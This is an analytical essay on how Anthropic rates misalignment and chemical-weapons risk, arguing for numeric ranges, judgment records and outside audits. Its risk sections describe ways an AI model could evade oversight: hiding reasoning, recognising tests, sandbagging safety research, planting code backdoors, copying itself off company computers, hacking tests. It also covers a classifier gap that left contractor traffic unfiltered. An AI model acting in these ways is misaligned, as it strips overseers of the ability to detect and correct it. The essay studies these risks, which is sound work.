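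For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relies partly on having seen no severe cases in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways to the new ones. This reliance matters most for Model 2, which had not been through the full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also has some experimental evidence. When it deliberately trained models to misbehave pervasively, the misbehaviour was easy to notice.

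The remaining factors depend more on expert belief. Mowshowitz thinks the arguments about context-dependent misalignment mostly amount to "our experience suggests this". The share of harm that Anthropic would prevent is also largely a forecast, because no catastrophe of this kind has tested its defences. Anthropic thinks a hidden flaw would be hard to insert and few people would want to cause a catastrophe, so it sets aside deliberately engineered misalignment. Mowshowitz objects that someone could insert a flaw for a modest purpose and cause much worse harm than they intended.

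### Multiplying "low" by "low"

A rating of "low" can cover very different risks. As an illustration, suppose a harm of 1 is a full catastrophe and 0.1 is a tenth as bad. If the three factors for one kind of misalignment are each 0.1, their product is 0.001, equivalent to a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If they are each 0.3, the product is 0.027, or about one in 37. Many people would call both 0.1 and 0.3 low, but the second product is 27 times the first. A director who would delay a release at a 1 percent risk would go ahead in the first case but delay in the second.

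The wording also makes it hard to tell which factor matters most. Suppose known misalignment has a probability of 1, a harm of 0.01 and an unprevented share of 0.1, which gives a risk of 0.001. Suppose context-dependent misalignment adds another 0.001. For pervasive misalignment, suppose a probability of 0.01, a harm of 1 and an unprevented share of 0.5, since Anthropic claims only that such harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. That gives 0.005, so pervasive misalignment accounts for five-sevenths of the total risk of 0.007, even though Anthropic considers it very unlikely.

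A reader who accepted all of Anthropic's wording could arrive at a total of 0.007 by taking "very unlikely" to mean one in 100, or 0.0025 by taking it to mean one in 1,000. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic would be unlikely to mitigate a pervasive problem that it had failed to detect. If Anthropic prevented none of the harm, the total would rise from 0.007 to 0.012.

### If Claim 1 is false

Multiplying the factors is also a problem because they are not independent. Several depend on Claim 1, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without someone noticing. Anthropic's evidence is that its models do badly on tests of whether they can reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning, and disguise their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with such abilities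 might recognise the tests.

If Claim 1 is false, all three factors would rise. The lack of observed misbehaviour would be much weaker evidence that there is none, a hidden problem could do more harm before anyone responded, and less of that harm would be preventable.

Suppose the three factors are each 0.1 if Claim 1 is true, which multiply to a risk of 0.001. If the claim is false, they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, for a risk of 0.2. Someone who is 95 percent sure of Claim 1 should put the overall risk at 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.011. Nearly all of that comes from the 5 percent chance that the claim is false. Averaging each factor separately would give 0.12, 0.12 and 0.135, which multiply to about 0.002. That is less than a fifth of the actual risk, because multiplying the averages treats the factors as independent.

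Claim 3 raises the same issue. Anthropic gives four arguments against pervasive misalignment. It concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" from two of them, "somewhat unlikely" from the other two, and "very unlikely" from all four combined. That can be sound reasoning. If someone starts at even odds and each argument independently divides the odds of misalignment by four, one argument brings the probability down to 20 percent and all four bring it down to 0.4 percent. But if each argument assumes that Anthropic would have noticed a problem, the arguments partly repeat one another, and the probability lies somewhere between those figures.

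Anthropic lists the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities among the limitations of its case, and it acknowledges that many other claims would fail if Claim 1 failed. A critic therefore knows to challenge Claim 1, but would also need Anthropic's confidence in that claim and its estimate of the risk if Claim 1 fails to know how much a successful challenge would change the rating.

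### Eight ways for a model to cause a catastrophe

All these factors concern eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic has listed. The pathways include a model holding back effort on safety research, planting backdoors in code for later models to use, copying itself to computers outside the company, and distorting decisions in major governments. In Claim 7, Anthropic argues that this list is sufficient. It has thought carefully about what could go wrong, and it believes each pathway is either unlikely or one it would detect and stop in time.

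Mowshowitz considers the list useful but disagrees that ruling out eight pathways rules out everything else. A company can prepare specifically for the dangers on its list, so its success against them is poor evidence about dangers it has not thought of. He compares this with testing a model on questions it was trained on. He also thinks the list focuses too much on deliberate harm. In his view, OpenAI's Hugging Face incident mostly involved incidental harm, including damage to the company's training pipeline, rather than an attempt to corrupt safety research.

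How much Claim 7 matters depends on how much of the total risk the eight pathways cover. If they carry a risk of 0.001, the total is about 0.0011 if they account for 90 percent of it, and 0.01 if they account for 10 percent. Anthropic could estimate this share roughly by checking what fraction of real incidents fit a pathway it had already written down. The sample would be small, and minor incidents may not resemble catastrophes, but a series of incidents that fit none of the eight would be strong evidence against Claim 7.

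### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic attributed the higher rating to uncertainty after the disclosures about hacking tests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic still thought its arguments "likely" supported a "very low" rating, and that Claude's review of the section disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about the change.

Anthropic's position can be consistent. Suppose the arguments imply a risk of one in 10,000, but there is a 5 percent chance that they are badly wrong and the real risk is one in 50. The overall risk is then about one in 900, even though the arguments have not changed. Mowshowitz finds a simpler problem in Claim 8, where Anthropic rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" means the same thing throughout, the overall rating could never have been "very low". He would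 be inclined to call the risk "medium".

The two ratings also cover different things. In February, Anthropic included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. It left these out in August, which should lower the rating. It also changed the harm it considered from "catastrophic outcomes" to "significantly harmful outcomes", which should raise the rating. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone how much of the increase from "very low" to "low" reflects the models and how much the new definition.

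### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic also revised its February rating of the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons, which had been "very low but not negligible". In August it decided that the February risk had been "low", because some of its safeguards had been off at the time.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers with its more capable models to block requests for help with such weapons. But until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web traces the gap to a flag meant only for internal use, which turned off the blocking and the logging.

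The February report listed two relevant protections. Anthropic had tested the classifiers through red-teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), and it manually vetted users who were exempt from the classifiers. Neither protection covered the contractors. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and many of those companies had no screening that could have stopped even the individuals and small groups that this part of the report is about. Anthropic later wrote that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

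The tests measured how well the classifiers worked when they were on, but the rating was correct only if they were on wherever they were needed. Suppose they stop 95 of every 100 attackers who face them. If ten of 100 attackers become contractors and never face a classifier, 14 or 15 get through instead of five. More red-teaming of the classifiers would not have revealed that some attackers could avoid them. The lack of alarms was no reassurance either, because the flag had also turned off the logs that could have triggered one.

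If someone had written down "The classifiers run on all traffic from people outside the company", an engineer could have tested the claim by trying every route into the model with a harmless request that should be blocked. A reviewer reading the report would have had little chance of finding the gap. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Reviewers who have only the report can check whether its claims support one another, but they cannot discover a route that the company has forgotten.

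Anthropic later checked for misuse by having Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the contractors had written. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

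This is fairly reassuring about the 62, because staff read them all. It is weaker evidence about the 378 red-teaming transcripts, because staff read only 30 of them. Finding no misuse in those 30 is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with more than 30 bad transcripts in the whole set. Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors, and that attacker's requests would have looked like everyone else's. Raising the old rating was therefore reasonable even though staff found no misuse. Anthropic also concluded that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely, which is a reason to doubt other ratings that depend on safeguards.

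### Looking for a definition

Neither report defines its rating words. In the August report, Anthropic defines terms such as "pervasive", "severe" and "unmitigated", but Mowshowitz found no strict boundary between "very low", "low" and "medium", and he called the conclusion "kind of vibey". Anthropic had come closer to a definition in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that "very low but not negligible" meant the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe, which leaves readers to decide what "significant" means.

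Anthropic also uses the words loosely. In February's summary table, three ratings begin with "very low" and one is "low", but the next paragraph calls all four risks "low". In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk had increased but stayed in the same category, so readers could not tell whether it had risen by a tenth or tenfold.

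In February, Anthropic explained that a "very large increase" in the chance of a global catastrophe could mean a proportional increase of 50 percent or more, but it did not say what the starting chance was. A 50 percent increase raises a 10 percent risk to 15 percent, and a 0.1 percent risk to 0.15 percent. Anthropic also promised to assess both the risk its models add to what other developers' systems already pose and the risk if every developer behaved as it does. These two risks could differ enormously, yet the summary table gives each threat a single rating.

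### What people hear in such words

Intelligence analysts met this problem in 1951, when an American estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

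The same could be true of METR, which agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. If Anthropic meant one in 10,000 and METR meant one in 100, they disagreed by a factor of 100. Kent proposed assigning each phrase a range of probabilities, so that "probable" would mean 75 percent, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7 percent, give or take about five.

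The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted a scale of this kind:

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers use it. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They asked 223 people to read 13 sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probabilities the writers had in mind. The readers' answers were closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, and varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Readers understood the probability terms more consistently when a numerical range appeared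 beside each one. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 study of more than 10,000 people across 24 countries and 17 languages.

Where the numbers appear makes a large difference. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested how 924 people interpreted phrases from a probability scale that American intelligence agencies use. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 66 percent of the time when a numerical range followed the phrase in brackets, compared with 32 percent when they saw no guidelines. Putting the ranges in a separate window or a pop-up note did not help much, so defining "low" in an appendix to a 186-page report probably wouldn't either.

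Words are especially misleading for small probabilities. European guidelines on medicines use "rare" for side effects that affect between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 patients. In *Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information to Patients About the Side Effects of Medicines* (2004), Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry gave 120 people taking statins either the guidelines' terms or percentages. People who read that pancreatitis was a rare side effect put its likelihood at 18 percent on average, compared with 2.1 percent for those who saw the percentage. Both groups overestimated it. So "low" may alarm some readers of a risk report and falsely reassure others.

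### Words or ranges

The argument for rating risk in words is that nobody has a sound method for producing numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed such an event and no field has a record of predicting one, yet the public will take the figure for an expert estimate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is also wary of reducing many entangled considerations to a made-up number. Hubinger's figure does not contradict Anthropic's "low", because his figure covers all AI over ten years and Anthropic's rating covers only its current models, but many readers would miss the difference.

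Gold's objection is strong against a figure such as 3.2 percent but weaker against a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100, because the range shows how little anyone knows. Readers are also likely to treat "very low" from the same company as an expert estimate, and the phrase gives them less chance of noticing that the experts disagree.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) provides some evidence that rounding estimates into words wastes information. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues replaced the numbers in 888,328 forecasts of world events with the broad categories that common phrases imply, and the forecasts became consistently less accurate. But those forecasters were predicting events whose outcomes were soon known, and many of them got regular feedback. Nobody has had such practice at predicting AI catastrophes, so people may only be skilled enough to sort those risks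 into very few categories.

Anthropic could not use the climate panel's scale unchanged, because the scale's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from zero to 1 percent. A risk of one in ten million and a risk of one in 200 would get the same rating. Bands that each span a factor of ten would suit rare catastrophes better. If "low" meant between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, estimates of one in 2,000 and one in 8,000 would both be "low", and the company would not have to claim that it could tell them apart.

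The panel's other scale would be more useful, because it rates confidence separately from probability, based on the amount of evidence and the level of expert agreement. Anthropic had only one scale in August, so it had to express greater uncertainty as greater risk. With a separate confidence scale, it could have reported that its central estimate was unchanged but its confidence had fallen.

### A rating that someone could check

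Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is not a practical check. A year without one is nearly as likely if the annual risk is one in 37 as if it is one in 1,000. It would take about 114 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower figure by 20 to one.

A company could check a "low" rating more quickly by forecasting smaller events, such as another break-in during a test or finding another route without classifiers. If these events happened more often than forecast, the company should also revise the ratings that depend on the same assumptions.

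Outsiders can check the reasoning sooner if the rating is detailed enough. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, publishes this: "We estimate a chance of between one in 20,000 and one in 500 that our current models will cause more than 1,000 deaths in the next 12 months by acting on aims we did not intend. We have low confidence in this range. If the models can evade our oversight unnoticed, the chance is about one in 20."

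A reader now knows which models, harm and period Alder means, and can compare the rating with next year's. The reader can also work out that Alder must think undetected evasion is at most 4 percent likely, because 0.04 × 1/20 is one in 500. If Alder's safety staff thought it was 10 percent likely, evasion alone would bring the risk to one in 200, and Alder would have to change the range or one of the other two figures.

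## Does recording judgments improve them, and what should a record contain?

A reader can check whether Alder's published range fits its other figures, but not how the company arrived at any of them. For readers to check that too, Alder's staff would have to write down their judgment calls while they still remember the reasons. A judgment record describes one such call in perhaps a page. Engineers, climate scientists, intelligence analysts and medical researchers keep similar records, but their formats weren't designed for decisions like Alder's.

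### Nine fields

The record starts with the question, worded so that it doesn't assume an answer. For example, "Which challenges should count towards the score?" is better than "Should we remove the broken challenges?", which draws attention to only one kind of fault. The record then gives the choice and the alternatives, including any that a competent colleague would defend. The reasons should cite evidence that others can find, such as numbered test logs.

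The record then lists who decided, when, and what they had already seen, such as the model's score. Anyone who disagreed should write their objection in their own words, because a colleague's summary may weaken it.

The team must also work out what it would have concluded under each alternative. An argument diagram has places for assumptions and justifications, but an author can fill them all in without doing this calculation. Finally, the record describes an observation that would reopen the question and sets a date for looking at it again. Without a date, the team will reconsider only if somebody happens to make that observation.

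### A completed record

Alder's nine faulty challenges are a good test of the format. Six were failures with a dead server, and three were successes with the answer in an open file. Suppose Alder's engineers find them a week before release, when the score is 27 of 50 and the pass mark is 60 percent.

| Field | Alder's entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which of the 50 challenges should count towards the score? |
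| Choice | Exclude all nine faulty challenges. The score is 24 of 41, or 58.5 percent, which is below the mark. |
| Alternatives considered | (a) Count all 50. (b) Exclude only the six broken challenges. (c) Exclude only the three with exposed answers. (d) Repair all nine and run them again. |
| Reasons and evidence | Nobody can attack a server that is down, and reading an open file takes no hacking skill. Two engineers checked every log against the same list of faults (log numbers attached). Repairs and reruns would take eight working days. |
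| Who decided and when | The head of evaluations, on March 4, knowing the original score and the release date of March 12. |
| Dissent | From one of the engineers: "We are a point and a half under the mark with nine results missing. We should wait for the rerun." |
| Conclusion under each alternative | (a) 27 of 50, or 54.0 percent: below. (b) 27 of 44, or 61.4 percent: crossed. (c) 24 of 47, or 51.1 percent: below. (d) Crossed if the model solves at least six of the nine. |
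| What would reopen it | Six or more successes in the rerun, or one more broken challenge among the remaining failures, because 24 of 40 is exactly 60 percent. |
| Review date | March 18, after the rerun. |

An auditor who reads this six months later can open the nine logs and confirm the faults. They can also see that Alder checked the successes as well as the failures for faults, and that the head of evaluations already knew the score.

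The auditor can also use the record to work out how fragile the result was. If the model does as well on the nine repaired challenges as it did on the other 41, it has about a 45 percent chance of solving at least six of the nine and crossing the threshold. The engineer was asking Alder to wait eight working days for that result. The auditor might well decide that Alder should have waited, even though every entry in the record is accurate.

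Next the auditor would look for the March 18 review. If the model solved seven of the nine, its score became 31 of 50, or 62 percent, and Alder had released a model above its own threshold. If nobody made an entry on March 18, Alder missed its deadline.

The auditor could learn more from a collection of records. Suppose that 17 of Alder's last 20 close calls went in favour of release. If each call had been equally likely to go either way, 17 or more would favour release about once in 800 times. That would be a good reason to read the 17 records closely, though it would not prove bias, because sound decisions need not divide evenly. The auditor could also count how often the dissenters turned out to be right.

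### What other fields write down

Safety engineers keep a hazard log, which lists each danger with its causes, controls, the person responsible and whether the matter is closed. Many projects also have an assumption register, which lists what the plan takes for granted. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, added "signposts" to this idea. A signpost is an event that would show an assumption is failing, so it serves the same purpose as the observation that reopens one of Alder's records.

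The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks its authors to give a "traceable account" of each main finding, explaining how they got from the evidence, and the extent of agreement about it, to their stated level of confidence.

American intelligence agencies adopted analytic standards in 2007, which Tetlock and Mellers reproduce in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Analysts must separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions, consider alternatives where appropriate, and explain any change from earlier analysis. A developer that followed the last rule would have to disclose a new way of counting time-outs even if the headline score stayed the same.

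In preregistration, researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. The closest equivalent for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemical and biological weapons is a reporting standard called STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts, some of them from AI companies.

| Practice | What it captures | What it usually leaves out |
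|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Each danger, its controls and its owner | Ways of analysing the danger that the team rejected |
| Assumption register | What the plan takes for granted | What the team would have concluded from a different assumption |
| Traceable account | The route from evidence to a confidence rating | Which authors disagreed |
| US intelligence standards | Sources, assumptions, alternatives and changes of view | A date for review |
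| Preregistration | The planned analysis, with a date | Choices that come up after the data arrive |
| STREAM | Test methods, disagreements and results that would have changed the conclusion | Who made each choice |

STREAM has 28 criteria, and several concern judgment calls. For full credit, a developer that used only some of a test's questions must explain how it chose them. It must state whether it set its pass marks before or after the test, and whether it had registered in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, what results would have changed its conclusion. It must also report how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and summarise any notable disagreements. If there were no disagreements, it must explain how it would have handled them. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test.

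Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used 23 criteria from STREAM to compare the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met eight of the criteria for at least one test, and another eight were only partly met. No report even partly met the other seven, which included describing what results would have changed the conclusion. The researchers had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed.

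One of their examples shows how much an unexplained alternative can matter. OpenAI tested o3 on troubleshooting problems in virology labs, using a format with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent, so o3 seemed no better. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio had not yet published it. But a note that the easier format might hide differences between strong models would have warned readers not to make much of the tie.

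### What activity logs leave out

Anthropic plans a much larger record of a different kind. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target of January 1, 2027 for "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities". AI systems will search these records for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or by the models themselves. Anthropic also wants to use the records to find training data or methods that conflict with the constitution, its published description of how Claude should behave.

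Such a log might show that an engineer removed nine challenges from Alder's test at 2:15 p.m. on March 4. It would not show why, or that a colleague wanted to wait for a rerun, unless somebody had written this information down. Staff might also settle the question in a conversation that the log doesn't record.

But an activity log is very useful for checking a judgment record. If the record states that Alder chose its exclusion rule before it saw the score, the log can show who opened the results file and when. It can also reveal changes that have no judgment record.

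For its roadmap, Anthropic already keeps a dated list of changes with reasons, which is closer to a judgment record. In May, for example, it moved the deadline for the first phase of a project on extreme security from May 15 to September 30, saying it was moving resources to broader security improvements that it expected to do more good. The entry includes the choice, the alternative, the reason and the date, but not who decided or whether anyone objected.

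The company also archives the original wording of its goals, so readers can check its claims of success. In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the security project. The earlier version of the goal, in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), included physical security controls in the prototype, and the October update acknowledged that the company had not focused on them.

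Another October entry shows why a record needs a condition for reopening the question. Anthropic had checked a sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. That may be sensible, but the check could also have found nothing new because it is poor at detecting problems. Anthropic could plant a few conflicts in the data to test whether the check finds them, and state what result would make it resume the check.

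In its risk reports, Anthropic promises to review decisions to use new models internally between reports, including whether those decisions still look reasonable given new information. METR's example framework is weaker on this point. The developer keeps descriptions of its evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years, but it promises only to keep track of key decisions and some of the reasons behind them, and may not have documents on these ready.

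### Evidence from registered trials

The best-known evidence that recording changes results comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered outcomes before publication for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

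Without registration, a researcher who measures ten outcomes can present whichever one improved as the main one. Some evidence suggests the later researchers could have done this, since 12 of their 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If free to choose, they could have reported a positive result in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials, depending on whether those 12 include the two successful trials. That is 48 to 56 percent, close to the 57 percent before 2000.

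Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Every registered trial was also recent, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out a shift from placebos to existing treatments as the comparison, because the share of trials using placebos hardly changed.

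Judging by their first year of funding, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it had registered before publication, possibly years after it started. For those trials, registration could have discouraged researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it is unlikely to have improved the original design.

Studies that compare registered and unregistered work from the same field have found less evidence that registration changes results. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, possibly because companies registered the trials they expected to go well. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered studies reported positive results about as often as others, and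 effects of about the same size. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated in advance how large a sample they needed.

Registered reports, a stricter form of registration, look more promising. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment with 353 researchers, who compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and no lower for creativity. Researchers who choose this format may be more careful to begin with, so the format may explain only part of the difference.

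Researchers who file a plan may not follow it. In 2021 Aline Claesen and colleagues compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans. Only two followed their plan completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none. Many of the departures concerned sample sizes, statistical methods or rules for excluding data, which is also where Alder's problem arose.

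Departing from a plan can be right. If Alder had promised to count all 50 challenges, excluding those with broken servers would still have been reasonable. Readers could see from a preregistered plan that Alder had changed its rule, and learn why from the judgment record. Alder needs both, because preregistration cannot cover a fault that nobody foresaw.

### Evidence from research on accountability

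A record may also change how people think if they expect someone to read it. Tetlock and Mellers define accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under what rules and with what consequences. In some experiments, accountable people gave more accurate probabilities and took evidence against their own views more seriously. In others, they became defensive, persisted with failing projects or were persuaded by arguments that only sounded good.

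In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock found that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. Alder's head of evaluations would therefore benefit most from knowing at the start that an independent expert will read the record. If the only reader is a chief executive who obviously wants to launch, the head of evaluations may just look for arguments the chief executive will like.

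It also matters whether people must justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or answer for its results (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments that favour process accountability but argue that this research has blind spots. Many of the experiments took place in a single laboratory session, with tasks for which the researchers already knew the right answer and the best method, and safety evaluation does not share these conditions.

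*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a more realistic test, a ten-month forecasting tournament with up to 137 questions about world events. Forecasters held accountable for both process and outcomes were more accurate than those held accountable only for process. Process accountability made forecasters better at sharing useful knowledge.

Reviewers could use Alder's record to judge both process and outcome. The reasons and alternatives show the process, and the March 18 review provides an outcome. Few safety judgments have an outcome so soon, but many eventually have one, such as a repaired test, a broken safeguard or an incident after release.

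Either kind of accountability can go wrong. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process rules can become a bureaucratic ritual for deflecting awkward questions. Outcome targets encourage manipulation. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year, shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services they had not yet received. An evaluation team that earned credit for correct judgments could similarly fill its records with easy ones.

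This research gives developers good reason to decide in advance whatever they can and to have someone independent read the records. The evidence that simply writing down reasons improves decisions is much weaker.

### Objections

The obvious objection to keeping records is the time they take. If each record takes two hours and an evaluation involves ten important judgments, the team will spend 20 hours writing them, often in the busiest week before a release. This is a small part of the effort of testing a frontier model, and much of it is arithmetic that the team ought to do anyway. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. The longer delays come from acting on what a record reveals. Alder could write its entry in an afternoon, but the rerun would take eight working days.

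A company's lawyers may worry that a record will be used against it in court. If someone used Alder's model to attack a water company, for example, the victims' lawyers could cite an engineer's written warning. Alder might therefore tell its staff not to write objections down. But courts can already obtain emails and chat messages, and a careful record may help a company show that it took a risk seriously. A government could also protect parts of the record from use in lawsuits. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, and a 2005 law protects some of the analysis that hospitals do of their own mistakes, but not the patient's medical record. A similar rule for AI could protect candid discussion while leaving the decision and the test logs available to courts. It would also make some negligence harder to prove, so the protection should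 be narrow.

Records can contain commercially valuable details or dangerous ones, especially about biological weapons. STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive material out of its public report if it shows the material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Anthropic already gives its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Most of Alder's record would need no protection, because knowing that six servers failed to start would not help anyone attack a power grid.

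It is harder to stop people from inventing reasons afterwards. Alder's head of evaluations might exclude the nine challenges to keep the launch date, then justify the exclusion in writing on grounds of fairness. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, in which accountability sometimes led people to emphasise information that was acceptable to those they answered to over the most accurate information. People writing a record for an audience could do the same.

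Timestamps help a little because they show whether the reason came before or after the result. Letting dissenters write their own entries also helps. Even an insincere reason has some value because it sets a precedent. Alder excluded faulty challenges on both sides this time, so it would have to explain itself if it excluded only the failures next time.

### Which judgments deserve an entry

The last objection is that a company could bury ten important records under a thousand trivial ones. Limiting records to judgments where a defensible alternative would change the decision would prevent most of this. The decision includes whether to release the model, which safeguards to use, and what risk rating to publish.

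Removing six broken challenges would change the result for Alder's model, so the choice needs a full record. The same choice for a model far below the threshold needs at most a line in the test log. If people disagree about whether an alternative is defensible, the team should record the judgment, because the disagreement is evidence that a competent person would defend the alternative.

Several choices can matter together even if none matters alone. Suppose the model had solved 25 challenges, or 50 percent. Removing the six broken ones would raise the score to 57 percent. A larger token budget that let the model solve two more would raise it to 54 percent. Both scores are below the threshold, but the two changes together give 27 out of 44, or 61 percent. To deal with this, Alder could also record any choice that moves the score at least a third of the way to the threshold. Here that is 3.3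 points, so both choices would qualify.

The test works only for choices that somebody has noticed. Anthropic's staff could not have recorded the reasons for leaving the contractors' platforms without classifiers, because they had not thought of those platforms as a risk. A team may discover some of these choices when a newcomer asks why it does things a certain way, or when someone compares the records with the activity logs.

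### A trial at a developer

Tetlock and Mellers recommend controlled field trials before an organisation adopts a new system of accountability. A developer could run one on judgment records. Each time a judgment met the test for an entry, a computer would randomly assign it to one of two groups. For the first group, staff would complete all nine fields before deciding. For the second, they would decide as usual and note only the result.

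A separate team, with more time and no knowledge of which group a judgment belonged to, would later repair the tests, rerun them and make each decision again. The trial would measure how often this team disagreed with the original decision. If the team disagreed with 30 percent of the ordinary decisions and 15 percent of the recorded ones, the trial would need about 120 judgments in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A developer that faces 20 such judgments per model would need 12 models, so several developers would probably have to pool their results.

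Staff who get used to listing alternatives may start listing them for the other group too, which would make the records look less useful than they are. Assigning whole teams to one method would reduce this problem, but a company has few evaluation teams, and they differ in skill. A third group could complete the same nine fields knowing that an outside expert would read them. If only that group made better decisions, the improvement would come from expecting a reader rather than from the form. If all three groups did equally well, developers would still have a reason to keep records, because auditors need them, but they could no longer claim that the records improve decisions.

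## Can outsiders contest and audit a developer's judgment?

An auditor who reads Alder's record of the nine faulty challenges might check procedure, such as whether anyone held the review planned for March 18. The auditor might also check whether the reasoning justified a release. An auditor with power over the decision might make Alder wait for the rerun.

Without that power, the auditor could object and Alder could still release the model on March 12. Few existing arrangements go further than that.

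| Arrangement | Checks procedure | Checks reasoning | Can change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Yes | No | No |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Slightly | Yes | No |
| Assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | If within their scope | If within their scope | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Can request a review | Only if the case relies heavily on comparison with other developers |
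| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only if a statement is false or misleading | Fines afterwards |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concluded in January that outsiders lack reliable ways to tell whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains get more rigorous outside scrutiny.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

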